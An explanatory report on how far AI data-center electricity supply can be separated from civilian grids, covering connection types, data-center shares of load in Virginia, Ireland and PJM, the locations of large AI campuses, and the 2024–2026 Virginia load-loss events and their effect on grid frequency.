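# How separable AI data-center power supply is from civilian electricity grids

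## What does it mean for a data center to share the public grid?

A data center is a building or campus full of computer servers and the machinery that cools them. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a primer for the US Congress, reports that roughly half of a data center's electricity runs the computers and about another 40 percent runs the cooling. Artificial intelligence needs so much computing that developers now build campuses of one gigawatt (GW) or more. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most data centers draw their power from the same network that serves homes, hospitals and waterworks.

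Separability here means how far AI computing can lose its power or its buildings without civilians losing electricity. Strikes on data centers in the Gulf in 2026 made this a practical question. The answer depends on what data centers and civilians share, which is easiest to see by following the power from the plant.

### From the power plant to the data hall

A power plant generates electricity at about 25,000 volts, and transformers then raise it to as much as 765,000 volts for transmission, according to the University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability*. A higher voltage moves the same power with less current, so the wires can be thinner. These high-voltage lines make up the transmission grid. At a substation, where lines meet, transformers lower the voltage to between 4,000 and 13,000 volts, and local distribution lines carry the electricity from there. A final transformer lowers it to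 120 volts for the house, according to Lehigh University's *Transporting Electricity*.

A large data center usually takes its power from an earlier point on this route. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity* (2026), some very large users, such as heavy industry, buy power directly from the transmission system. A 1,000 MW campus is also a very large user. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, applies its large-load rules from 75 MW at a single site, and the Virginia utility Dominion starts at 50 MW, according to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025).

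The COMPASS Research Consortium's *On-Site Power Generation Technologies Reshaping the Future of Data Centers* describes two further layers in the traditional design, both on site. Batteries power the servers for the first seconds or minutes of an interruption, and then diesel generators take over. This backup power, which most homes lack, lasts as long as the fuel does.

Whether an outage affects both a data center and nearby homes depends largely on where their supply routes divide. Most outages begin in the distribution system, according to the Congressional Research Service. A tree that falls on a neighborhood line can cut power to several streets without affecting a data center supplied from the transmission grid, but a failure further upstream can affect both.

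### Balance, frequency and voltage

Power lines store almost no electricity, so generation has to match load (the demand for electricity at a given moment) second by second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's high-voltage system, explains this process in *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021). The system consists of four separate networks called interconnections. The generators in each one turn in step, like parts of a single machine. Frequency is the speed of that machine, normally 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. It rises when power plants supply more than customers use and falls when they supply less.

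NERC also compares the grid to a town's water system, in which pumps fill the tanks and customers drain them. Frequency corresponds to the water level, which settles to the same height everywhere once several towns connect their pipes. A data center in Virginia and a house in Florida are on the same interconnection, so they share the same frequency.

Grid frequency can fall only slightly before utilities deliberately disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, a step called load shedding. Zahedi and colleagues report that equipment at Ameren, a Midwestern utility, begins load shedding at about 59.3 hertz, roughly one percent below the normal 60 hertz. Ameren sheds about a tenth of its load at that point, and further blocks of about the same size at 59.0 and 58.7 hertz.

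Voltage, the electrical pressure at a particular place, is more local, and it can sag in one district while staying normal in another. A fault, meaning a short circuit or a broken line, usually causes a sudden sag. Protective equipment normally isolates the fault within a fraction of a second, but until then voltage dips across the surrounding area.

Most household appliances get through such a dip with a flicker. Many data centers lack enough ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a dip. Their equipment reacts by switching the site to its own backup power, which is called a load transfer. The computers keep running, but the grid abruptly loses as much demand as a town uses. On July 22, 2026, a fault on one transmission line in Northern Virginia caused numerous data centers to do this at once. About 3,000 MW of load disappeared and the frequency spiked, according to Henry in *Large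 Load Risk*. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that after two events of this type in Virginia, utilities received complaints about flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators and air conditioners. Neither event did major damage to the grid. In a worse event, voltage and frequency could drift far enough to make other customers and power plants disconnect as well, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that such disconnections could cascade.

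Operators keep spare capacity, called reserves, ready for the opposite problem, a sudden loss of supply such as a plant failure. In NERC's water system, a town on its own needs a standby pump as big as its largest working pump. Towns with connected pipes can share standby pumps, and losing any one pump lowers the common water level less. Similarly, a 1,000 MW campus running alone on four 250 MW generators needs a fifth to cover the failure of one. With a grid connection, it can rely on everyone else's spare capacity, which is a large part of the connection's value.

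### Four ways to connect a 1,000 MW campus

The industry often uses "behind-the-meter," "off-grid," "islanded" and "co-located" interchangeably, as Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) complain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* Behind-the-meter generation only means power plants on the customer's side of the grid connection, whether or not that connection works. Holbrook and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead sort sites by their physical connection. This is the better way to assess separability, because the connection determines what happens when something breaks.

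A grid-supplied campus takes all 1,000 MW from the public network and has generators only for backup. Lawson and colleagues find that this is the most common arrangement and the one most developers prefer. Many data centers whose owners have signed a contract with a particular wind farm or nuclear plant are also supplied this way. The usual contract changes who pays whom but not the physical connections, so the plant delivers its power to the grid and the data center takes its power from the grid.

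A grid-parallel campus can draw power from its own plant and the grid at the same time. The sizes of the two sources matter greatly, and Holbrook and colleagues give three examples. One campus has a 250 MW plant and may import up to 1,000 MW. Another has a 1,200 MW plant and the same import limit. A third also has a 1,200 MW plant but may import only 250 MW.

An export-only campus runs on its own plant and may sell the surplus to the grid, but may not import power to run its computers. An off-grid campus has no operating grid connection. Few sites are off-grid. Lawson and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 2 GW of behind-the-meter generation of any kind was running at US data centers in mid-2026.

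Give the export-only and off-grid campuses a 1,200 MW plant too, and suppose that each campus is running at its full 1,000 MW when something fails:

| Connection | The public grid goes dark | The campus's own plant stops |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | All 1,000 MW needs backup power | Does not apply |
| Grid-parallel: 250 MW plant, 1,000 MW import limit | At least 750 MW needs backup power or shuts down | The grid has to supply 250 MW more |
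| Grid-parallel: 1,200 MW plant, 1,000 MW import limit | The campus can continue if it separates cleanly | The grid may have to supply 1,000 MW at once |
| Grid-parallel: 1,200 MW plant, 250 MW import limit | The campus can continue if it separates cleanly | At least 750 MW needs backup power or shuts down |
| Export-only: 1,200 MW plant | The campus can continue if it separates cleanly | The campus needs backup power; the public loses up to 200 MW of exports |
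| Off-grid: 1,200 MW plant | No direct effect | The campus needs backup power; no direct effect on the public |

A campus that opens its grid connection and runs on local generation is in islanded operation. To separate cleanly, it must make that switch during the disturbance that brought the grid down, and its power plant must be able to run without the grid, which not every plant can do.

A data center can also move between these categories. Many developers power a site with on-site generators until the utility connects it to the grid, then keep the generators as backup. xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis did this, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

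### Why an export-only site is still on the grid

An export-only campus is not electrically independent of the public grid, even though it never buys electricity from the grid for its computers. The campus connects to the plant, the plant connects to the grid, and all three operate at the same 60 hertz.

Suppose the 1,200 MW plant is supplying 1,000 MW to the campus and 200 MW to the public grid when a pause in AI training cuts the campus's load by 300 MW for a few seconds. The plant cannot reduce its output instantly, so it sends up to 500 MW into the public grid, and generators elsewhere have to reduce their output to keep the frequency steady. When training resumes, they have to increase their output again. The campus therefore relies on the public grid to balance its load even though it imports no power.

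The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, reached the same conclusion about co-location, the practice of placing a data center beside a power plant that supplies it directly. Its *Order on Show Cause Proceeding, Directing Compliance Filings, Establishing Paper Hearing* (2025) concerned PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C. FERC found that co-located data centers use the grid's moment-to-moment balancing even when they draw no energy from it. They also benefit from black start, the ability of certain plants to start without outside power and so restore a grid after a blackout. Many of the plants beside data centers cannot do this.

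Constellation and Vistra, two power-plant owners that opposed the utilities in the dispute, accepted that charges for some of these services could be reasonable. That makes the technical point hard to doubt, even though the utilities had a financial motive for arguing that co-located sites should pay for the grid. FERC upheld the point in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026). The order defines a plant as fully islanded only when the plant and its load are both electrically isolated from the transmission system, so an export-only site is not fully islanded while its breaker to the grid is closed.

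### What a campus and a city may share

Data centers share wires and substations most visibly with civilian customers. If one substation serves both a data-center campus and a suburb, losing it can cut power to both.

A data center and a city that share no substation still have the same grid frequency if they belong to the same interconnection, and a voltage dip can spread across a whole district. A disturbance at a data center can therefore affect homes several miles away.

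Data centers and civilian customers may also depend on the same generating capacity, which is limited on the coldest evening of the year even if separate lines serve them. Robb (2026) told Congress that 13 of the 23 areas in NERC's latest ten-year outlook face challenges in securing enough supply, partly because of demand from data centers. Building a private plant does not always end this dependence. PJM told FERC that large loads with their own generation can draw on the public system when that generation fails.

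A data-center campus with its own gas turbines and no grid connection may still burn gas from the pipelines that supply a city's power stations and furnaces. The Congressional Research Service lists weaknesses in fuel supply networks, including gas pipelines, as a risk to grid reliability.

Finally, civilians use computing services that run in data centers, including payments, medical records and government websites. If the data center hosting these services stops, people lose them even if their homes still have power. Changing how the data center connects to the grid cannot prevent this.

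A data-center campus on the public grid can share wires, frequency and voltage, generating capacity, fuel, and computing services with a nearby city. Going off-grid removes the shared wires, the shared frequency and voltage, and the campus's direct claim on public generating capacity. The campus and the city would still share computing services, and they might still share a fuel supply.

### Two questions

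People who ask whether AI power is separable from civilian power tend to run two questions together.

If an attack destroys a data center, the grid suddenly has too much generation. Whether the city loses power depends on how much load vanished, how quickly, and whether the blast or fire also damaged equipment that serves other people.

An attack or accident that knocks out the power supply can leave too little electricity or no path to deliver it. Whether the data center or civilian users are then left without electricity depends on who has backup power, how long the fuel lasts, and whom the grid operator disconnects and reconnects first.

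A data center can be well protected against grid failures and still make grid disturbances worse. With good batteries and full fuel tanks, a grid-supplied data center may run for hours or days while the city around it is blacked out. But researchers at the Belfer Center note that the combined behavior of many backup systems during a disturbance can add to the stress on voltage. In July 2026, the grid in Northern Virginia lost 3,000 MW of load even though no data center had been damaged.

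## Where is AI computing concentrated, and how much of the local power does it use?

Most of the data centers that switched to backup power in July 2026 are in Loudoun and Prince William counties, Virginia, just outside Washington, D.C. Dominion released preliminary load figures for them in August, alongside Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), a presentation to PJM's operating committee. Dominion groups the data centers into "load pockets," with maximum loads of about 4,248 MW for the Loudoun pocket and about 2,186 MW for the Prince William pocket. Dominion's whole zone, which covers much of Virginia, set its record load of 25,192 MW on July 3, 2026.

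### Virginia's share of peak load

The maximum loads of the Loudoun and Prince William pockets add up to 6,434 MW, or 25.5 percent of the zone's record. This sum is an upper limit on their combined load, because Dominion notes that the loads are non-coincident, meaning the pockets peaked at different times. Both may also have been below their maximums when the zone set its record. If both were at 90 percent of their maximums in that hour, they would have made up 23 percent of the zone's load.

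By contrast, leaving out other data centers lowers the estimate. Dominion lists two smaller pockets, of 384 MW east of Richmond and 519 MW in Mecklenburg County, and says there are more data centers outside all four pockets. Counting all four raises the ceiling to 29 percent. Dominion puts data centers at 27 percent of the previous peak record but doesn't show the calculation. A fair estimate is that data centers account for about a quarter of peak load.

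The share can be higher when the zone is not at its peak, because data centers run day and night while homes and offices use less power at some hours. Just before the July disturbance, at 7:56 a.m., the zone's load was 17,448 MW. About 3,870 MW then moved to backup power (Henry's figure of 3,000 MW matches only the first of two drops), so data centers made up at least 22 percent of the load. If both large pockets had been at their maximum, they would have made up 37 percent.

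Weather still determines when the zone's power demand peaks. The July record came on a 100°F day, and the second-highest peak, 24 MW lower, came on a 13°F day in February. Data centers need power on both days, while homes need the most cooling on the first and the most heating on the second.

### From one zone to thirteen states

Large computing sites use a smaller share of the power across a wider area. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) puts the existing computational load from sites of 50 MW or more at around 10 GW across PJM's whole territory. The *Planning* chapter of PJM's 2025 annual report gives the record summer peak as 165 GW, set in 2006. On those figures, the load from large computing sites is about 6 percent of PJM's record peak, and well over half of that load may be in Northern Virginia.

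The PJM-wide percentage is more relevant to frequency, and the Virginia percentage is more relevant to voltage and the capacity of local lines.

PJM forecasts up to 30 GW of additional large computational load by 2030. According to Power Magazine, PJM expects its peak to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 30 GW of that. PJM's annual report implies a starting peak of about 150 GW. If all the growth happened, computing would make up around a fifth of the peak across 13 states, close to its share in Dominion's zone today.

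Some of the forecast load may well not arrive. PJM keeps no queue of its own for new loads and relies on utilities to report them (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests*, 2026). A developer looking for the fastest connection can ask several utilities for power but build at only one site. PJM now makes utilities ask their customers about duplicate requests, and it expects firm commitments, such as a signed service agreement, for the near-term years of the forecast. It counts projects further out as non-firm.

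Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimate that a planned purchase of generating capacity could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW now that utilities have lowered their large-load forecasts (Howland, 2026, *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Until PJM publishes its next long-term forecast in January 2027, 30 GW is best treated as an upper limit.

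### Ireland's share of yearly energy

Ireland has a similar figure, but it measures data centers' share of the country's metered electricity. The Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2025, or 23 percent of the total, up from 1,240 GWh, or 5 percent, in 2015. Irish homes used 28 percent in 2025. Total consumption grew by about 8,400 GWh over the decade, and data centers account for roughly three quarters of that growth.

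A gigawatt-hour is one gigawatt of power used for one hour, so 7,663 GWh over the 8,760 hours in a year is an average load of about 875 MW. The load is also steady, whereas household use jumps in winter. The CSO's quarterly figures imply an average of about 843 MW in the first three months of 2025 and about 902 MW in the last three, and part of that rise came from new growth during the year.

A steady load makes up a larger share of electricity demand when other customers use less. In 2025, data centers accounted for 23 percent of Ireland's electricity use, and other customers averaged about 2,900 MW. As an illustration, data centers drawing a constant 875 MW would account for 16 percent of demand on a cold winter evening when other customers drew 4,600 MW, and 32 percent on a summer night when those customers drew 1,900 MW.

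For the same reason, Ireland's 23 percent and Virginia's 25.5 percent are not directly comparable. Virginia's figure is data centers' maximum loads as a share of a record peak. Dominion does not publish yearly energy use for the same data centers, but their share of the yearly total would probably be higher, because other customers' demand is well below its peak for most of the year.

Planners checking whether there are enough power stations need to know data centers' share of demand on a winter evening. Grid operators worried about many data centers disconnecting at once have more reason to look at the share on a summer night, when it is higher and fewer other loads and generators are running.

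The CSO's meter data doesn't label data centers, so the CSO identifies them by searching for the names of known operators, reading industry reports, looking online, and checking what business the largest electricity users are in. FactCheckNI (2026), a Northern Irish fact-checking organization, reviewed the 23 percent figure and found it sound. There is no agreed definition of a data center, and Ireland has about 2.6 million meters, but a small number of easily identified sites use most of the data-center electricity, so missing a few server rooms would barely change the total. The figure excludes power that data centers generate behind the meter, so their true consumption is somewhat higher.

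International comparisons are less reliable. FactCheckNI quotes two estimates of data centers' share of Britain's electricity use, 2.5 percent from the national system operator and 5.8 percent from a think tank. Ireland leads every available ranking by a wide margin, though the exact margin is uncertain.

Data centers must make up a much larger share of electricity use in and around Dublin than the 23 percent they make up nationally. FactCheckNI cites a 2024 report by ICIS, a market-data firm, which found that 97 percent of Irish data centers are in Dublin. By comparison, London, Frankfurt, Paris and Amsterdam each have 30 to 45 percent of their country's data centers. These percentages count sites rather than megawatts.

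### Cloud clusters and AI campuses

Loudoun County and Dublin grew as centers of cloud computing, the business of renting out storage and computing over the internet. Cloud companies tend to build near cities, where there are fast network links, many customers and skilled staff. (Dominion says that its two large pockets process 70 percent of the world's internet traffic. It gives no source, and the number should not be relied on.)

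The largest AI campuses are mostly somewhere else. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, tracks 99 AI sites. Texas has 15 of them, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. Epoch measures size by IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers themselves. Cooling and other equipment add another 20 to 50 percent. These were the five largest in late 2026:

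| Campus | IT power | Surroundings | Public grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 MW | Memphis, a city of more than 600,000 people | Tennessee Valley Authority region |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | Former farmland by a small Indiana town | PJM |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | A mid-sized city in west Texas | ERCOT |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 MW | A business park near Columbus, Ohio | PJM |
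| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | Outer suburbs of Atlanta | Southern Company |

Together these five campuses have about 4,400 MW of IT power, close to the maximum load of the Loudoun pocket. Loudoun's demand is in one county, while the campuses are spread over five states and at least two of the continent's four interconnections. The comparison is loose because Epoch's numbers are capacities without cooling and Dominion's are total loads.

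Individual campuses are still enormous relative to the communities around them. San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The New Carlisle campus has more capacity than that, beside a town of about 2,000 people. It covers 1,200 acres and will eventually draw 2.2 GW, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that workers began clearing land in February 2024, 398 MW was running by June 2025, and the campus passed 1,000 MW in October 2026.

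However, New Carlisle's capacity is less than 1 percent of PJM's record peak demand, at about 1,240 MW including a 20 percent allowance for cooling. It probably uses more power than all the other customers in its neighborhood combined, but losing it would affect the wider grid about as much as losing one large nuclear reactor.

Memphis is an exception to the rural pattern, because its two campuses are in or beside a large city. They have used both the city's grid and their own turbines. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reports that the older site, Colossus 1, was receiving 150 MW from the local utility in May 2025 and had asked for 150 MW more. For Colossus 2, the company behind the campus installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are also close to big cities, so large campuses are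 not always rural.

New construction seems to be moving away from cities. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that developers plan 67 percent of new US data centers of all kinds for rural areas, where energy is cheaper. Epoch AI's list of the largest planned AI campuses includes sites in Wisconsin (2,263 MW of IT power), New Mexico (1,750 MW) and Louisiana (1,632 MW), all due in 2028. The record for a single AI data center's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

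A rural campus shares its lines and substations with fewer civilian customers, but it is still on the same grid. New Carlisle and Loudoun County, for example, are several hundred miles apart, but both are in PJM.

### China and the Gulf

China has an official policy of locating computing away from its big cities. Under its Eastern Data, Western Compute program, the government has encouraged companies to build computing infrastructure in the interior, which has more land and renewable energy. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that much of the infrastructure serving the eastern seaboard is now being built in the less populated west.

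Irene and Nick, writers at the newsletter ChinaTalk, disagree in *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*. They cite 2025 data from a government research institute in which Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu lead the provinces, followed by Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The top three are all in the east, and Hebei surrounds Beijing. Only four of the program's eight official hubs are remote, and they argue that most new capacity goes to the outskirts of rich eastern cities.

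Both accounts may be partly right, because one describes where companies are now building and the other mostly describes where computing already is. But the provincial ranking is stronger evidence of where a power failure would hit computing today, and it supports ChinaTalk's account. Some of the western capacity is also idle. The article cites a state newspaper's report that one western center had filled less than half of its racks and used less than 30 percent of the servers in them.

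The western sites that do run AI are much smaller than the American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's campus near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, at 170 MW of IT power, about a seventh of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the VNET site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has 221 MW now and will have 700 MW in 2027. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* classes both places as remote hubs. They are far from Beijing and Shanghai, but Hohhot itself has more than three million people.

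The evidence on large AI campuses in the Gulf is mostly about plans. The Modern War Institute reports that the governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to projects of several gigawatts, but these plans are weak evidence of AI's current share of the local load. The Amazon sites that Iran struck in 2026 served banks and payment platforms, so at least part of their work was ordinary cloud computing.

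### How much of the load is AI?

None of the regional figures separates AI from other computing. A utility's meter records how many megawatts a building draws, but not whether they run a chatbot, a payroll system or a video service. Dominion and the CSO count data centers of every kind. Wharton's presentation gives NERC's draft definition of a computational load site, which puts business software, AI and cryptocurrency mining in one category. PJM based its own category on emerging definitions like this one.

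Epoch AI's database tracks sites that run specialized AI chips, but it also has gaps. Epoch's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and can miss data centers below about 100 MW. It may also omit AI companies that rent part of an older cloud building. Each of its IT power estimates has about an 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

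Capacity also overstates consumption. The 99 sites could draw 20.4 GW with cooling included, but Epoch says average use is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which would be about 12 to 16 GW.

Estimates of the world's AI power capacity agree on the order of magnitude. If the AI computing that Epoch has not found uses power at the same rate as the computing it has found, the total is around 44 GW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts the total at tens of gigawatts and estimates that AI accounts for only a few percent of yearly US electricity consumption. In Dominion's zone, by contrast, data centers of all kinds account for about a quarter of peak demand.

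A rough calculation suggests that AI makes up about a fifth of the load in Virginia's two large pockets. It assumes that the state's seven AI sites are of average size for Epoch's list, which would give them a capacity of about 1,400 MW, against a combined maximum of 6,434 MW for the two pockets. The true share could be well above or below a fifth because the seven sites may be larger or smaller than average, some may be outside the pockets, and the calculation leaves out AI chips in ordinary cloud buildings.

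The uncertainty matters for separability. Cutting power to the Abilene campus would mainly stop AI computing, whereas cutting it to Loudoun County's data centers would stop an unknown amount of AI computing and many of the online services that civilians use.

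## If data centers suddenly stop drawing power, does the surrounding grid stay up?

The surrounding grid has stayed up so far. Since 2022, faults in Virginia, Texas and Ireland have caused hundreds or thousands of megawatts of load to drop off the grid within seconds, and none of these events led to a widespread blackout. They are useful natural experiments because most of the grid was working normally when the load disappeared. The largest loss of data-center load was in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026.

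### Ninety seconds in Virginia

At 7:56 that morning, a conductor on a 230,000-volt line pulled loose from its fitting and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment cut off the line within two or three sixtieths of a second, as it should. It then tried to switch the line back on. Utilities program this step, called reclosing, because many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves almost at once. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and voltage dip.

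According to a preliminary Dominion timeline included with Wharton's presentation, the line had six faults in 81 seconds. It tripped at 7:56:09, reclosed and tripped again. Its two ends then reclosed separately at 7:56:25 and 7:56:30, and again at 7:57:25 and 7:57:30, before the equipment locked the line out.

Dominion logged a loss of 2,970 MW of load at 7:56:33. This raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW disconnected at 7:57:40. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* attributes the second loss to the high voltage, but the last two voltage dips came only 10 to 15 seconds before it and may also have contributed.

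Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. PJM ordered power plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the reliability standard allows 30. Meanwhile, neighboring grids absorbed much of the surplus, as PJM's outflow rose from 2,119 MW to 5,304 MW in half a minute. The data centers went back to grid power within 30 minutes.

Published totals for the event range from about 3,800 to 3,900 MW because they measure different things. PJM's load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, and load in Dominion's zone fell by 3,869 MW. PJM also reported a peak of 3,928 MW, but that is its area control error, which measures the imbalance between supply and demand and was already minus 246 MW before the fault. Dominion's two logged losses add up to a higher figure, 4,069 MW, perhaps because some load had returned before the second loss.

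The companies' clocks or sampling intervals don't quite match either. PJM's load had fallen by the full 3,779 MW by 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion logged the second loss. This makes it hard to tell which loss caused the frequency peak.

### Why data centers leave a working grid

The best explanation comes from an almost identical earlier event. On July 10, 2024, a surge-protection device failed on another 230,000-volt line, and reclosing produced six voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review* found that each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, with voltage at 25 to 40 percent of normal. About 1,500 MW of load dropped off, all of it at data centers and disconnected by their own equipment rather than the utility's. The loss was spread over 60 connection points and 25 substations, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational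 Loads* (2026).

A data center's batteries are usually part of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over when the voltage dips. The common battery design returns the servers to the grid soon after the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the load only briefly. Another design uses a spinning flywheel that carries the load while a diesel engine starts. With that design, staff usually have to switch the load back to the grid by hand, so a single short dip can keep it off the grid for much longer.

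Many data centers also count voltage dips. NERC found that a typical setting is three dips within one minute, after which the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. This is reasonable for a single building, since a third dip in a minute suggests that something is wrong with the supply. But a line that recloses several times onto a permanent fault routinely produces three dips. In a 2024 incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment and did not return for hours.

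In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in a personal capacity, describes this as a failure to coordinate two protection systems. Switching to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers costs a great deal, so owners choose cautious settings. Companies then copy the same design from campus to campus, so the sites all react together, and settings that are sensible for each building can produce a bad result for the region.

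Dip counting may also explain the July 2026 losses. Dominion logged the first loss eight seconds after the third dip and three seconds after the fourth. But the dip-counting explanation is an inference, because Wharton says only that the data centers' voltage ride-through was probably the cause.

Evidence from Texas better shows how much the response varies between sites. *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024* (Gravois, 2025) examines 24 faults that affected cryptocurrency mines, which are also large computing loads. On May 1, 2024, voltage at four neighboring mines dipped to the same level, about 87 percent of normal on a combined measure of the three phases. One mine's load fell by 8 percent, another's fell by 20 percent, and the other two mines' loads fell to zero. Because the dip was the same, the difference probably came from the mines' own equipment and settings, some of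 which owners can change.

These events are getting bigger. Virginia again lost about 1,500 MW of data-center demand on February 17, 2025, and more than twice as much in 2026. On Ireland's smaller grid, Brandon Owens, founder of the data platform AIxEnergy.io, lists four events that followed faults on 220,000-volt equipment. Data-center demand fell by 74 MW in January 2022, 204 MW in December 2022, 321 MW in January 2025 and 387 MW in May 2025.

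### How far the frequency moves

A simple approximation links the size of a loss to its effect on frequency:

change in frequency ≈ lost load ÷ frequency response

Frequency response is the imbalance, in megawatts, needed to move the grid's frequency by a given amount. It comes largely from power plants that automatically cut their output as frequency rises. It varies from hour to hour, but past events give a rough value. In July 2026, a loss of 3,779 MW of demand raised the frequency by 0.092 hertz, assuming it started at exactly 60 hertz. That is about 41,000 MW per hertz, or 4,100 MW per tenth of a hertz.

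| Event | Load lost | Rise in frequency | Load lost per 0.1 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3,779 MW | 0.092 hertz | about 4,100 MW |
| Virginia, July 2024 | about 1,500 MW | 0.047 hertz | about 3,200 MW |
| West Texas, December 2022 | about 1,560 MW | 0.235 hertz | about 660 MW |

If the frequency peaked before the second loss in July 2026, only the first 2,970 MW should count, which gives about 3,200 MW per tenth of a hertz, the same as in 2024.

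These values imply that the Eastern Interconnection, the network that includes Virginia, can lose a very large amount of load without its frequency rising too far. If all of PJM's roughly 10,000 MW of large computing load disappeared at once and nothing else tripped, frequency would rise by 0.24 to 0.31 hertz from the normal 60 hertz. That would be a serious disturbance, but frequency would stay well below 61.2 hertz, the level up to which PJM proposes that data centers should run indefinitely, so the first failure would probably come from something other than frequency.

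Texas has much less room to absorb a sudden loss of load, because ERCOT's grid is a separate interconnection. The Texas event in the table involved a loss about the size of Virginia's in 2024, but it moved the frequency five times as far, and recovery took more than 12 minutes. About 112 MW of generation also tripped, which made the net surplus slightly smaller. Only part of the lost load was computing. Oil and gas sites accounted for the largest share, and ten large electronic loads for about 162 MW. The event is still a fair test of how the grid would respond to losing data centers, because frequency depends on how many megawatts are lost, whatever they were powering.

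An earlier set of Texas events supports the estimate. Owens reports that a single industrial site on the Gulf Coast repeatedly dropped 400 to 700 MW of load, and frequency rose as high as 60.11 hertz. If the largest drop caused the highest frequency, frequency rose by a tenth of a hertz for about every 640 MW dropped. At that rate, the July 2026 loss would have raised the frequency in Texas by almost 0.6 hertz.

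The speed of the frequency change also matters, because power plants need time to react. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains that this speed depends on inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy rotating machines provide. The initial rate of change equals the lost demand times the normal frequency, divided by twice the energy stored in those machines. Texas RE (2026), the body that monitors reliability in the Texas grid, reports that the lowest hourly inertia in 2025 was 118.3 gigawatt-seconds. In that hour, losing 3.2 GW of demand would have made the frequency rise initially by about 0.8 hertz per second, giving fast equipment about half a second to act before the rise reached 0.4 hertz. Batteries can react that quickly. Texas RE reports that they are improving the state's frequency response, so the 2022 figure probably understates that response now.

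A small island grid has fewer plants that can cut their output when demand drops, and less rotating machinery to slow the resulting rise in frequency. The island of Ireland runs as a single system, and its cables to Britain use direct current, so the two grids do not share a frequency. The 387 MW of demand lost in May 2025 was about a tenth of the Republic's average load that year, and a somewhat smaller share of the whole island's. A tenth of PJM's load on the morning of July 22 was 10,000 MW.

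### A limit of 3,200 MW in Texas

ERCOT's published limit for sudden load loss is 3,200 MW, according to Bigbee's *NOGRR Comments* (2026). If the sites in one area that are likely to trip during a voltage dip together draw more than that, outages of generation and load could cascade. ERCOT was using a limit of 2,600 MW in September 2025, according to its *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025). The additional batteries may explain some of the increase. Virginia lost more load than either limit in July 2026, so the same event could have been dangerous in Texas.

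ERCOT has also simulated how much load a single fault could disconnect. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) used a model of the 2028 grid with about 20 GW of large loads and simulated faults at 147 points, with protection clearing each fault normally. It found four groups of loads that could each lose between 5,438 and 5,957 MW, far above the limit. None of the groups was using more than 3,200 MW at the time of the study, so part of Texas's current safety margin comes from campuses using less power than they are approved for. ERCOT plans to monitor each group and limit the risk as the groups grow.

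They could grow quickly. By April 2026, companies had asked ERCOT to study more than 375,000 MW of computing load for connection by 2030. Most of it will surely never be built, but 3,200 MW is less than 1 percent of the total.

### High voltage can spread the damage

Voltage is the more immediate problem near the data centers. Heavy power flows lower the voltage along a line, so utilities install capacitor banks to raise it. When the load suddenly disappears, the capacitors are still raising the voltage, and it jumps. In 2024 it reached 107 percent of normal before operators switched some capacitors off.

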